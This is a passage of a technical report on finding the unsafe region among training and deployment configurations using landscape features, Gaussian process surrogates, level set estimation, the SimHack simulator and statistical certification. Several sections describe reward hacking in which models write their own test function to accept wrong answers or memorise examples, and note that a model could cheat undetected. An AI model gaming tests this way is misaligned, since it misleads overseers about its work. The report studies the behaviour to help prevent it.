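*Exploratory landscape analysis* calculates dozens of features from a limited sample. These include how well a straight line or a quadratic curve fits the scores, how the scores are distributed, and how closely the best configurations are grouped. Researchers compare these features with those of artificial functions with known shapes.

*HPO × ELA* (Schneider, Schäpermeier and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 tuning landscapes with 360 problems from a standard set of test functions. The landscapes came from tuning two, three or five settings of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on each of ten datasets. Each landscape was sampled at 50 configurations per setting. The tuning landscapes resembled test functions with few separate optima, and most of the two-setting landscapes had large plateaus.

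Developers could use the features to judge whether a simple surrogate is likely to fit the safety measurements. Kurtosis, one of these features, rises when a few extreme values account for most of the spread. If results are scored 0 or 1 and 4% of a sample is unsafe, the excess kurtosis is about 20, whereas the plateaus in the XGBoost landscapes gave negative values. High kurtosis is a useful warning that a simple surrogate may fit poorly, but it appears only if the sample includes the extreme values.

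Doerr, Dréo and Kerschke (2019), in *Making a Case for (Hyper-)Parameter Tuning as Benchmark Problems*, tested 243 configurations of a genetic algorithm with five parameters, but their sample missed an important region. The best configuration needed about 43,400 evaluations on average to solve its task, although earlier work had found configurations that needed about 29,000. Yet 62 of the 66 landscape features they calculated fell within the range of the standard test functions. Features within the usual range therefore don't show that a sample has covered every important region.

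### Which parameters affect safety?

*Variance decomposition* divides the variation in a landscape among its parameters and their combinations. A parameter's main effect is how the result changes with that parameter, averaged over all the others. The remaining variation comes from interactions between parameters.

In the grid with the 2 by 2 unsafe block, the learning rate and the KL penalty each account for about 17% of the variance, and their interaction accounts for about 67%. A model that adds only the two main effects would predict an unsafe rate of 36% inside the block, where the true rate is 100%, and 16% in the 32 safe cells that share a row or column with the block.

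Main effects become even less useful when a region depends on more parameters. If a region spans a fifth of the range of each of five parameters, each parameter by itself accounts for only about 0.13% of the variance. A developer who dropped parameters with small main effects would drop all five. The *total effect*, which also includes every interaction involving the parameter, is about 80% for each of them. Total effect is therefore a better way to rank parameters, though it requires a sample that includes some unsafe configurations.

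Pushak also warns against relying on main effects, using the example of |*x* − *y*| with both inputs between −1 and 1. The thesis attributes all of the function's variance to the interaction, but the correct figures are 80% for the interaction and 10% for each input. In Pushak's XGBoost landscape, one setting accounted for 52.6% of the variance, and no other accounted for more than about 2.5% by itself. Yet all but one of the other settings had a statistically significant effect in at least 17% of the landscape. A few very bad values of one parameter can dominate the total variance and make the other parameters seem unimportant.

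*Clever Algorithms* describes an earlier statistical model, by François and Lavergne (2001), that relates an evolutionary algorithm's parameters to its performance. A developer could fit such a model to safety measurements, but it would need interaction terms to represent a danger that arises only from a combination of settings.

*Relevance Estimation and Value Calibration of Evolutionary Algorithm Parameters* (Nannen and Eiben, 2007) introduced REVAC, a method that tunes parameters and estimates how relevant each one is. REVAC starts with values spread evenly over each parameter's range, then tries configurations and gradually narrows each spread towards the values that perform well. A parameter whose spread has to become very narrow is highly relevant, because good performance depends on setting it precisely. REVAC measures the narrowing by the fall in entropy. For example, entropy falls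 by three bits if the values end up spread evenly over an eighth of the range.

Nannen and Eiben tested REVAC on artificial landscapes and found that it recovered the parameter relevance they had built in, even with irregular noise. Using it on real genetic algorithms, they found that the mutation rate mattered much more than the crossover rate.

A developer could run REVAC in reverse, narrowing the spreads towards high unsafe rates. However, REVAC estimates each parameter's relevance separately, so it ignores interactions. Suppose a model is unsafe when a high learning rate is combined with a weak KL penalty, or a low learning rate with a strong one. Unsafe configurations then include both high and low values of each parameter, so REVAC could rate both parameters as unimportant.

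### What the performance landscapes looked like

Pushak tested eight landscapes of machine-learning methods, each with three to eleven settings. Five showed no significant evidence of a second basin. A sixth had only one measurement per configuration, but it would also show no significant evidence if its scores were uncertain by just 1.36%. The other two, both for neural networks with nine settings, did show significant evidence, because of 3 and 41 configurations out of 62,208.

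Those 41 configurations were closer together than chance would explain. They were about 4.7 steps apart on average, while the average in 1,000 random sets of the same size was never below 9.6. They formed 18 shallow dips, which a tuner could safely ignore. A landscape that looks simple overall can therefore contain small pockets, and pockets of that size might matter in a safety landscape.

None of the eight landscapes was convex, so having a single basin did not imply a simple bowl shape. For the four neural-network landscapes, the fitness-distance correlation was between 0 and 0.03. Interactions between parameters were also common, but they rarely prevented a search from finding the best configuration. Pushak ran searches that tuned each parameter just once, in many different orders, and almost always reached a configuration statistically tied with the best. The same procedure would be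 a poor way to find the 2 by 2 unsafe block, because it would succeed only if it started in one of the block's rows or columns, which make up 36% of the grid.

Huang and Li found that most landscapes are fairly smooth, based partly on *loss assortativity*, a measure similar in purpose to Moran's I. Many of the landscapes had only one optimum. Some, especially those for decision trees, had more, up to dozens, but the extra basins were usually small. Landscapes of neural-network designs had considerably more local optima. The study did not cover transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

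The optimizers that first motivated this research fit the pattern only partly. The map of differential evolution described earlier had one smooth valley, but Pushak notes that Pedersen's map of particle swarm optimization, another population-based method, had two distinct regions of good configurations. Doerr and colleagues also cite cases in which a small change to one parameter makes performance exponentially worse, including one with an abrupt threshold.

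### Smooth performance does not imply smooth safety

A smooth performance landscape does not mathematically limit how quickly safety can change. Even when two measures both vary smoothly, they can rank the same configurations differently. Huang and Li found this with XGBoost when they compared training error with error on new data. Both landscapes were smooth, but their rankings had a median correlation of only 0.34. Typically, about 13% of the configurations in the best tenth of one landscape were also in the best tenth of the other, compared with 10% by chance.

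On one dataset, the largest gaps between training and test error came from combining a high learning rate, deep trees and a small share of the data for each tree, though none necessarily produced the worst result alone. An unsafe region could also depend on a combination of settings, but the training error can't show where it is.

Li, Pandey and Chen's multiplication experiments provide more direct evidence, because reward stayed flat across three learning rates while cheating rose steeply.

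As in weight space, the choice of score also affects how smooth a landscape looks. Schneider and colleagues used log loss, which depends on the probabilities a model assigns and which they acknowledge is smoother than accuracy. They also used the same data split throughout each landscape to reduce noise. A safety test that counts harmful answers is more like accuracy, so its score may change more abruptly.

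### Choosing parameters and locating a region

Total effects are the most useful of these statistics for choosing which parameters to scan, as long as the developer calculates them from *s*. The developer can then use random walks to help decide how many values of each chosen parameter to test. Small training runs may make this practical. Huang and Li found that using a tenth of the training data usually gave much the same ranking of configurations as using all of it, with median correlations above 0.85 in most cases. They compared only performance, so a developer should check with a few full-size runs that safety rankings also carry over.

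A developer first needs at least one unsafe configuration to locate a region, and it has to come from sampling, multilevel splitting or an incident. Fitness-distance correlation can then show whether the unsafe rate rises towards that configuration, and the reversed version of Pushak's test can show whether the measured grid has a second peak. Neither method predicts *s* at untested configurations, so the developer needs a surrogate to draw the region's boundary between the tested points.

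## Can a statistical surrogate locate the boundary of an unsafe region?

A surrogate can locate the boundary of an unsafe region with a few hundred tests if the safety measure changes gradually and depends on few parameters. Most of the evidence comes from artificial functions and engineering problems. SimHack, the closest study of language models, predicts how long a model can train on a given recipe before cheating becomes widespread. Its predictions were fairly accurate for one kind of coding task. However, no surrogate can reliably reveal a narrow unsafe region between the tested configurations.

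### How a Gaussian process predicts untested configurations

The most common surrogate for this purpose is the *Gaussian process*. For each untested configuration, it gives a predicted value, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which measures the uncertainty of the prediction. If the model's assumptions are right, the true value lies within 1.96σ of μ about 95% of the time.

The main assumption is the *kernel*, a formula for how strongly the results of two configurations should be correlated, given the distance between them. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, use a kernel in which the correlation ρ falls exponentially with the distance *d*:

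ρ = e^(−*d*/ℓ).

The *length scale* ℓ controls how quickly the correlation fades. Suppose a developer has tested a single configuration and measured an unsafe rate *y*. Before that test, the model predicted a rate *a* everywhere, with standard deviation *v*. If the measurement is exact, the new prediction for any other configuration is

μ = *a* + ρ(*y* − *a*), with σ = *v*√(1 − ρ²).

In this example, *a* is 4%, *v* is 5 percentage points, and the length scale is one tenfold step in the learning rate. The developer measures an unsafe rate of 12% at a learning rate of 0.001. At 0.00126, a tenth of a step away, ρ is 0.90, so the model predicts 11.2% with an uncertainty of 2.1 points. At 0.01, a full step away, ρ is 0.37, and the model predicts 6.9% with an uncertainty of 4.6 points. Further away, the prediction approaches the starting guess of 4%. With many tests, the calculation combines all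 the correlations at once, and the computing time grows with the cube of the number of tests.

### Searching for a boundary instead of an optimum

Bayesian optimization uses μ and σ to find the best configuration. *Level set estimation* uses them to sort all configurations into those above a limit and those at or below it. *Gaussian process surrogates for failure detection* (Wang, Lin and Li, 2015) points out that the surrogate only needs to predict which side of the limit each configuration is on. A developer doesn't need to know whether a plainly unsafe configuration fails 60% or 80% of the time, so making the surrogate accurate everywhere takes more tests than necessary.

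A popular rule for choosing the next test is the *straddle* heuristic, which Bryan and colleagues introduced in 2005. Ngo, Phan Trong and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions*, use it with these values:

score = 1.96σ − |μ − *L*|.

The developer tests the configuration with the highest score. The score is positive when the range from μ − 1.96σ to μ + 1.96σ contains the limit *L*, so a negative score means the model can already predict fairly confidently which side of the limit the configuration is on. The table shows three candidate configurations when the limit is 0.10.

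| Candidate | μ | σ | Range | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.000 to 0.040 | −0.060 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.051 to 0.129 | 0.029 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.107 to 0.207 | 0.107 |

The developer tests C, the most uncertain candidate, even though the prediction for B is much closer to the limit. (The range for C includes impossible negative rates. Modelling the logarithm of the odds instead of the rate avoids this.)

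Another candidate, D, has μ = 0.30 and σ = 0.03. A search for the highest unsafe rate would test D next, since its range reaches 0.359. But its straddle score is only −0.141 because D is almost certainly unsafe, so another test there would not help locate the boundary.

Booth and Renganathan instead use classification entropy, which is highest where the predicted chance of exceeding the limit is closest to 50%. That chance is about 31% for B and 27% for C, so a developer who always tested the highest-entropy candidate would choose B. Testing B would sharpen a boundary the model has already found, but testing C is more likely to reveal an unexpected unsafe region.

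### Combining three sampling rules

Bayesian Safety Validation, the method that Moss and colleagues developed, uses separate rules for exploring the space and refining the boundary. It works even when each test returns only pass or fail. It also takes account of how likely each condition is to occur in use. In each round, it runs one test under each of three rules:

- Uncertainty exploration tests the point where σ is largest.
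- Boundary refinement tests the point where the predicted chance of failure is closest to 50%, with a small bonus for uncertainty.
- Failure region sampling draws a random point from the predicted failure region, favouring conditions that are likely in use.

The exploration and boundary rules also favour likely conditions at the start, but this preference fades as testing continues.

Moss and colleagues compared the rules on an artificial problem with two parameters and two separate square failure regions. Each version of the method had 90 tests, and they averaged the results over five random seeds.

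| Rules | Share of tests that found a failure | Error in the estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Boundary refinement only | 41.1% | 93.7% |
| Failure region sampling only | 70.7% | 21.7% |
| All three | 29.8% | 3.6% |

Boundary refinement alone tended to keep testing the edge of one square and neglect the other. Exploration alone estimated the failure probability almost as well as the full method, so the other two rules helped here mainly by finding many more failures to study.

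With 999 tests on each of three two-parameter problems, the full method's surrogate correctly classified 99.8% to 100% of the space. Surrogates fitted to evenly spaced or random points correctly classified 98.6% to 99.4%. But on two of the problems, their estimates of the failure probability were wrong by 17% to 58%, while the full method's were within 1%. Most of a space is easy to classify, so a surrogate can classify 99% of it correctly and still misplace the part of the boundary that matters most.

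Moss and colleagues also tested a neural network that detects runways in images from an aircraft's camera. They varied the angle of approach and the distance to the runway in a flight simulator, and counted a missed runway as a failure. Of 999 tests, 571 were failures, in several separate regions. The same number of tests sampled from the conditions expected in flight would have found only about six. The estimated failure probability, 0.58%, settled after just over 400 tests. These results show that the method finds failures efficiently, but they can't confirm that its boundary is correct, because nobody knows the true probability.

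A developer could apply the same method to deployment settings, using records of the settings operators choose to estimate how likely each one is in use. The method can still work when outcomes vary randomly. In a simulated navigation task where the same starting point could lead to success or failure, about 9% of the method's tests found a rare failure, compared with 0.041% for ordinary sampling.

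### Spaces with more than ten parameters

Gaussian processes become harder to use as the number of parameters grows. *High Dimensional Level Set Estimation with Bayesian Neural Network* (Ha, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) replaces the Gaussian process with a neural network. The method repeats each prediction with different parts of the network randomly switched off, and uses the spread of the predictions as the uncertainty.

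Accuracy here is the *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of points labelled above the limit that are above it, and recall is the share of points above the limit that the map labels correctly. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, so a map that labels everything safe scores zero, however small the unsafe region is. On a problem of designing alloys from 16 elements, the neural network reached an F1 of 0.90 within 300 samples, while the Gaussian process methods reached between about 0.65 and 0.80.

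Another of their tests is closer to mapping a learner's configurations, though it mapped prediction error rather than unsafe behaviour. They used a model that predicts how fast software runs under different settings, and mapped the combinations of settings for which its predictions were accurate. The two software systems had 14 and 33 settings, and the neural network again outperformed the Gaussian processes.

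Ha and colleagues suggest using a Gaussian process for up to about ten parameters and a neural network for more. Ngo and colleagues later found that the neural network also beat the plain straddle rule on two problems with only two parameters each, so the threshold is uncertain.

Ngo and colleagues returned to Gaussian processes but divided the work among many small regions. Their method, TRLSE, works as follows:

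1. Place several boxes at random in the space, and fit a separate Gaussian process inside each.
2. Move the centre of each box to the point where its local prediction is closest to the limit.
3. Enlarge boxes whose predicted values straddle the limit, and shrink the others.
4. Discard any box that falls below half its starting volume. Put a new one where a Gaussian process for the whole space has its highest straddle score.
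5. Test the point with the highest local straddle score in any box, update the models, and return to step 2.

At the end, the local models classify points inside the boxes, and the global model classifies everything else. The table shows the final accuracy on three problems. The last column, calculated for this report, gives the F1 from labelling every point as above the limit.

| Problem | Parameters | Share of space above the limit | F1, TRLSE | F1, labelling everything as above |
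|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side impact in a car design | 74 | 24% | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| Ackley function | 200 | 20% | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| Rosenbrock function | 1,000 | 20% | 0.42 | 0.33 |

The method was highly effective with 74 and 200 parameters, but with 1,000 it was only slightly better than a map with no information. It had the highest final F1 of four methods on five of the eight main problems and tied for the highest on another. The plain straddle rule did best on a car design problem with 124 parameters, where the target region filled only 3.3% of the space. That result matters for safety because an unsafe region may also be small.

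None of these studies tested a language model's training recipe, where each test would require a training run. On their real-world problems, Ha and colleagues began with five samples per parameter and added ten per parameter in each batch. At that rate, a recipe with 14 settings would need 70 training runs to start and 140 more for each batch.

### SimHack

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) comes closest to predicting which training recipes are risky. Its method learns from a few training runs how a model's behaviour changes, then simulates what would happen under other recipes, rather than fitting a curve to the safety results of many recipes.

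Deng and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with GRPO to solve programming problems whose tests had a loophole. In the main set of 992 problems, the prompt mentions a testing function but does not show it. A model can earn full reward by solving the problem or by writing its own testing function that accepts a wrong answer. In a second set, a model can earn full reward by memorising the examples in the question. The researchers collected 325 training runs with more than 19.3 million answers.

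They define the *onset* of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's answers are hacks. A model's initial hacking rate did not determine its onset. One model hacked more often than another before training but took longer to reach the halfway point. Onset also varied with the recipe and between repeated runs of the same recipe, so SimHack predicts a range of onset times:

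1. Before any training, have the target model answer each prompt many times (1,024 in the main set). Record the shares of answers that are correct, hacks or neither.
2. Choose the prompts for the next step according to the recipe, and draw random answers for each from its current shares.
3. Compare the reward for each answer with the rewards for the other answers to the same prompt, as GRPO does.
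4. Use these comparisons to update the shares for every prompt, including prompts that were not in this step.
5. Repeat until the simulated training ends, and record the onset. Run the whole simulation 100 times.

The update in step 4 works with the logarithm of the odds. Let Δ be the change in these log odds since training began, for one behaviour on one prompt. Leaving out a smoothing term, the new value is

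Δ + η(*A*Δ + *b*),

where η follows the learning rate, *A* strengthens or weakens the change so far, and *b* adds a new push. Both *A* and *b* depend on the answers drawn in that step. Suppose the answers to a prompt are 30% correct, 10% hacks and 60% neither. If training raises Δ for hacking by 1 and leaves Δ for correct answers unchanged, hacks rise to 23% of answers and correct answers fall to 26%.

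An answer to one prompt can affect behaviour on all the others, as Li, Pandey and Chen found with multiplication problems. With 992 prompts and two behaviours, there are almost four million possible effects, far too many to estimate separately from ten runs. SimHack instead gives each combination of prompt and behaviour a few short lists of numbers that describe how strongly it influences the others and how strongly it responds to them.

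### How accurate are SimHack's predictions?

Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion weights, then used it to predict the onset for a model with 4 billion weights under eight recipes that were not used in the fitting. For comparison, they trained the larger model ten times on each recipe and used five of those runs to predict the median onset of the other five, repeating this over 100 random splits.

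| Recipe for the larger model | Error, SimHack | Error, five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random prompt order 1 | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random prompt order 2 | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Hack-prone prompts first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Hack-prone prompts last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easy prompts first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 answers per prompt | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 answers per prompt | 8.5% | 22.3% |
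| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

SimHack also ranked the recipes by onset more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.67 for the five real runs.

The two perfect scores at the lower learning rate probably mean that hacking never became dominant there. Deng and colleagues count the last training step as the onset for any run in which hacking never becomes dominant, so both predictions would be exactly right. Without the lower-learning-rate recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

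SimHack's win over five real runs is also less surprising because the median of five runs varies a lot by chance, while SimHack can draw on 100 simulations. Its advantage nearly disappeared for early onsets, which matter more to a cautious developer. When Deng and colleagues scored predictions of the step by which a fifth of runs reach onset, SimHack's average loss was 0.079, compared with 0.083 for the real runs, and it did worse on three of the eight recipes.

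SimHack needs much less computation than training the larger model repeatedly. The ten small runs took about 133 hours of processor time, while a single run of the larger model took about 49. Training the larger model five times with each of the eight recipes would take about 1,960 hours. Each further simulation takes very little time on an ordinary processor.

Deng and colleagues also used SimHack to choose the order of the training prompts. They designed several orders by hand, picked four that did well in simulation, and trained real models on them. On average, the onset of hacking came 96.6% later than with four standard orders. The share of correct answers without hacking, measured before onset, was a relative 4.7% higher. They did not train models on the hand-designed orders that SimHack ranked lower, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from the simulator rather than from good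 designs. Across all eight orders, the rank correlation between simulated and real onset was 0.79.

### From predicted onset to a map of recipes

A developer could turn these predictions into a map by comparing them with the planned length of training. This is an inference, because Deng and colleagues rank recipes but do not draw or test such a map.

Suppose the developer plans to train for 200 steps and will accept a 5% chance that hacking becomes dominant by then. The developer simulates each recipe 100 times and counts how many runs reach onset by step 200. A recipe with a count of 3 would fall outside the predicted unsafe region, and one with a count of 40 would fall inside it. Five learning rates, four numbers of answers per prompt and ten prompt orders give 200 recipes, so the map would need 20,000 simulated runs. The developer could then use real training runs to test recipes with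 counts near 5, just as the straddle rule favours configurations that could fall on either side of the limit.

The map would need a margin for error. SimHack's average error on its worst recipe was 19%. If it predicted onset 19% too late, a predicted median of 238 steps would mean a real median of about 200, and half of all runs would reach onset before then.

Hacking in 50% of answers is also a very high limit. The simulations produce a hacking rate for every step, so a developer could set the limit at 5% instead. But Deng and colleagues measured accuracy only for the 50% limit.

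SimHack's evidence covers a narrow set of conditions:

- The error of 11.3% and the correlation of 0.85 come entirely from the loophole involving the testing function. For the memorisation loophole, Deng and colleagues show a single comparison, between simulations fitted to five small runs and five runs of the larger model.
- All the tasks are programming problems, and every recipe draws on the same pool of prompts. SimHack has learned nothing about how a new prompt would affect the others.
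- The ten runs used for fitting share one recipe. SimHack assumes that the size of each update scales with the learning rate, and the one recipe in the main test with a different rate is the one with the uninformative perfect scores. Separate comparisons suggest that SimHack does capture the general effect of the learning rate.
- None of the tested predictions involved changing the KL penalty, so they do not support a joint map of learning rate and KL penalty.
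- SimHack tracks only the hacking that a detector recognises. If a model learns to cheat in a way the detector misses, the recipe could look safe on the map.

### Narrow cliffs and wrong assumptions about smoothness

A surrogate fills the gaps between tests by assuming that nearby configurations behave alike. For example, a developer might use the exponential kernel from earlier, with the same length scale and *v* of 5 points, but a starting prediction of 1%. The developer tests two learning rates that differ by a factor of 1.6 and measures an unsafe rate of 1% at both. Halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, the model predicts 1% with an uncertainty of only 1.6 points. With a limit of 10%, the straddle score there is −0.059. Even if every answer at that learning rate were unsafe, the developer would test elsewhere as long as any other configuration scored higher.

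Adding random tests gives the developer a chance of hitting such a region, but the chance is small if the region is small. Knowledge of the system can help more. For example, AsFT found two defences to be sensitive to the learning rate, so a developer who uses either one should place tests close together around the range of learning rates where it works.

A standard Gaussian process uses the same length scale everywhere, which may be wrong for a safety landscape, since it could be flat over most of its area and steep in one place. Booth and Renganathan studied an artificial function with flat areas separated by a steep drop. They used a *deep* Gaussian process, which stretches and compresses the input space before making predictions, so its effective length scale can vary. This model could locate the boundary well with little data.

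A wrong model can also end the search too soon. On a set of 796 proteins, Ha and colleagues found that an existing Gaussian process method finished classifying after only a few samples and got many labels wrong. It stopped because its estimated uncertainty was low, but that estimate came from the same poor model as the predictions.

*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Level Set Estimation* (Mason, Camilleri and colleagues, 2021) proves that when the model is only approximately right, its error restricts how precisely the paper's method can locate the boundary, however many tests are run. Even with a correct model, a configuration whose true rate is close to the limit needs many measurements, because the number required grows with the inverse square of the gap. If the limit is 10% and the true rate is 15%, the gap equals 1.96 standard errors after about 200 independent answers. If the true rate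 is 10.5%, this takes about 14,400 answers. The developer may do better to leave a band around the boundary unclassified and avoid using any configuration in it.

Booth and Renganathan suggest another way to handle points near the boundary. In one example with two parameters and a limit of 150 tests, the surrogate's estimate of the failure probability was as good after 100 tests as after 150. They therefore stop refining the surrogate once its estimate has changed by less than the expected sampling error twice in a row. They use the remaining tests on the conditions the surrogate is least able to classify, and replace its predictions with the measured results. A developer could draw those conditions from the deployment settings that operators are likely to use.

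The choice of the first tests also matters. Booth and Renganathan tried fitting a surrogate to random samples of typical conditions, where failures were rare. The initial surrogate was so inaccurate that using it to choose later tests did not correct the map. A tuner's records may also contain few failures, so a developer should begin with tests spread across the whole space.

### Too many parameters and poor transfer between models

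With many parameters, almost every configuration is far from all the tested ones. The surrogate's uncertainty is then large and nearly the same everywhere, so the straddle rule gives little basis for choosing between configurations. Ngo and colleagues found that the rule often behaved like random sampling, and on their two problems with 1,000 parameters it identified almost none of the points above the limit.

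Dropping parameters that have small total effects on safety makes the problem easier. But if a dropped parameter matters and the developer fixes it at a safe value, the surrogate may be accurate for the remaining parameters and still miss the unsafe region entirely.

Small models reduce the compute needed to map the boundary, but a large model's boundary may lie elsewhere. SimHack's predictions carried over from 0.6 billion to 4 billion weights, less than a sevenfold increase within one family of models. It measures the larger model's behaviour before training to account for differences in where the two models start, but its data on how prompts affect one another come from the smaller model. If a hack appeared only in the larger model's runs, as it might, SimHack would have no data on how that hack spreads.

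The experiments by Khalifa and colleagues and by Li, Pandey and Chen, described earlier, are also reasons for caution, because the boundary depended on the starting model even when size was not the main difference between models.

A developer who maps recipes with small models should therefore train the full-size model with a few recipes from each side of the predicted boundary. If a recipe on the predicted safe side produces an unsafe model, the map is wrong at that point, and the developer shouldn't trust its predictions for neighbouring recipes without more full-size runs.

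## When can a configuration be declared safe?

A developer can declare a configuration safe once enough independent tests show that its unsafe rate is unlikely to exceed the chosen limit. The declaration covers only the kinds of prompt tested, and it is only as accurate as the judge that scored the answers.

A developer must assume that a configuration is unsafe and declare it safe only after collecting enough evidence to reject that assumption. Finding a hazard, by contrast, takes only one unsafe configuration. A surrogate's prediction is not enough to declare a configuration safe, though it can suggest which ones to test.

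### Trying more configurations means testing each one more

Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 1%. If a configuration fails on 1% of prompts, 299 independent prompts have a just over 95% chance of producing at least one failure. A developer who sees no failures in 299 such tests can therefore reject a failure rate of 1% or more at the 5% level.

That calculation holds for a single configuration. Suppose the developer tests 100, all slightly over the limit. Each has an almost 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one configuration passes is up to 1 − 0.9505^100, or 99.4%. The developer would almost certainly end up with an unsafe configuration that had a clean test record.

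The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted chance of error by the number of configurations. With 100 configurations, each must pass at the 0.05% level, which takes 757 tests without a failure.

| Configurations tried | Failure-free tests for each | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 299 |
| 10 | 528 | 5,280 |
| 100 | 757 | 75,700 |
| 10,000 | 1,215 | 12.15 million |

The number of tests per configuration grows slowly, because every additional safe answer multiplies the chance of a lucky pass by 0.99. Most of the extra work comes from having more configurations to test.

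A test that allows no failures can reject good configurations. One with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, would fail the 757-answer test 53% of the time. A longer test can allow some failures. For a single configuration, one failure in 473 answers is about as strong evidence of safety as none in 299, provided the developer fixed the number of answers in advance.

These tests apply to a finished model with fixed deployment settings. Runs of the same training recipe can differ, so each run counts as one test of the recipe. To show that fewer than 5% of fresh runs exceed the limit, a developer would need 59 consecutive runs that stay within it. Few developers could afford that for a large model, but they can test the one model they intend to release.

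### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of settings as a problem of testing many hypotheses at once. In the terms used here, their method works as follows:

1. List the candidate configurations before looking at the test data.
2. For each candidate, adopt the hypothesis that its unsafe rate exceeds the limit *L*.
3. Measure the candidate's unsafe rate on *n* independent test prompts, and calculate a p-value. This is an upper limit on the chance of a result at least that good if the hypothesis were true.
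4. Apply a correction for multiple testing, such as Bonferroni, and certify the candidates whose p-values are small enough.
5. Choose any certified candidate, such as the one with the best outer metric.

The developer chooses an error rate δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ, every certified configuration meets the limit. Because this guarantee covers the whole certified set, the developer can use the same data to pick the best performer from it. The set is empty if no configuration passes. The method requires no assumptions about how the model works or how smoothly safety varies.

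The choice of formula for the p-value matters when the limit is low. A common one, Hoeffding's, is e^(−2*n*(*L* − *ŝ*)²), where *ŝ* is the measured unsafe rate, which must be below *L*. With a limit of 1% and no failures, this formula needs 14,979 answers to bring the p-value down to 5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a tighter formula that reduces to 0.99^*n* in this case, so 299 answers are enough.

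*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) compares Learn then Test with ordinary tuning on an image classifier with 12 configurations and an error limit of 20%. Over 100 random splits of the data, ordinary tuning chose a configuration that exceeded the limit in 53% of runs, compared with 3% for Learn then Test. Both procedures pick the configuration with the lowest measured error, which passes the test if any configuration does. They therefore make the same choice whenever Learn then Test certifies a configuration, so the improvement must come from runs in which it certified none. Learn then Test can lead to a different choice when a developer tunes for performance and tests for safety, because the best performer may fail the safety test.

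### Using an order to avoid the correction

*Fixed-sequence testing* avoids dividing the error rate. The developer ranks the configurations in advance, from most to least likely to be safe, tests them in that order at the full 5% level, and stops at the first one that fails. The procedure can certify an unsafe configuration only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Each configuration therefore needs only 299 failure-free tests, however long the list is.

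Failures generally rose with temperature in the PreSafe models described earlier, so a developer could start at the lowest temperature and work upwards. If the order is wrong, the guarantee still holds, but the procedure is likely to stop early and miss safe configurations further down the list. A developer who is unsure of the order can start at several points and divide the error rate by the number of starts. With five starts, each configuration needs 459 tests.

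Some versions offer a weaker guarantee. Farzaneh and Simeone describe a search over 100 prompts for classifying film reviews with Llama 3 8B, with a limit of 20% on the error rate. The search keeps the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of certified configurations that break the limit, to 10%. The developer then deploys the shortest certified prompt to save on running costs. Shorter prompts tend to be less reliable, so the deployed prompt could easily be one that breaks the limit. For a safety limit, a developer who will deploy only one configuration should instead control the probability of certifying any configuration that breaks it.

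### Extensions and uses with language models

Ordinary p-values require a fixed number of tests. A developer who keeps testing until the result looks good will certify unsafe configurations too often. Farzaneh and Simeone describe an adaptive version that treats testing as a series of bets against the hypothesis that a configuration is unsafe. The developer starts with one unit of imaginary money and multiplies it after each answer by

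1 − *b*(ℓ − *L*),

where ℓ is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one, and *b* is the size of the bet. With *L* = 1% and *b* = 0.5, a safe answer multiplies the money by 1.005 and an unsafe one by 0.505. If the true rate is at or above the limit, the money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The developer can stop as soon as it does, after 601 answers with no failures or 739 with one early failure. This takes more answers than a fixed test, but the developer can check the results at any time and move effort to the most promising configurations. With 100 configurations, the target rises to 2,000 units.

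Another extension limits a high percentile of the loss instead of its average, because an average can hide severe outcomes. For example, a developer who scores answers for toxicity could require at least 99% of them to fall below a given score.

Most applications to language models use confidence thresholds, so that a model answers only if its confidence is high enough. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) tests 20 thresholds, each at a Bonferroni-corrected level. With an error limit of 20% on one set of common-sense questions, Learn then Test let Qwen2.5-32B answer 99.91% of questions with 15.98% errors. The paper's own method, which offers a different guarantee, let it answer 77.52% with 7.76% errors. The correction for 20 candidates therefore still allowed a very permissive threshold. *When Can Conformal Risk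 Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) instead scans 200 thresholds in a fixed sequence.

Sometimes no setting meets the limit. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), which allows continuous checking, tested thresholds on eight sets of questions. At an error limit of 30%, it found a valid threshold for all eight. At 5%, it found one only for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and did not act on the others. These experiments measured wrong answers rather than harmful behaviour, but the same statistics apply to any outcome a judge can mark as pass or fail.

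### SafeOpt and configurations nobody has tested

Learn then Test certifies only the configurations on its list. It also assumes that testing an unsafe configuration does no harm, which may be false when the test involves a patient, a robot or an agent with access to live systems. SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced for such cases, tries to avoid unsafe configurations throughout the search. It begins with at least one configuration that the developer already knows to be safe and expands outward:

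1. Fit a Gaussian process to the results so far, and calculate an upper and a lower limit for each configuration's unsafe rate.
2. Add an untested configuration to the safe set if a nearby safe one has a low enough upper limit.
3. Within the safe set, find the configurations that might be the best, and those whose results might allow the set to grow.
4. Test the most uncertain of these, and repeat.

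Step 2 relies on a maximum slope, *K*, for the safety landscape. If *u*(*x*) is the upper limit at a safe configuration *x*, then a configuration *x*′ at distance *d* is safe when

*u*(*x*) + *Kd* ≤ *L*.

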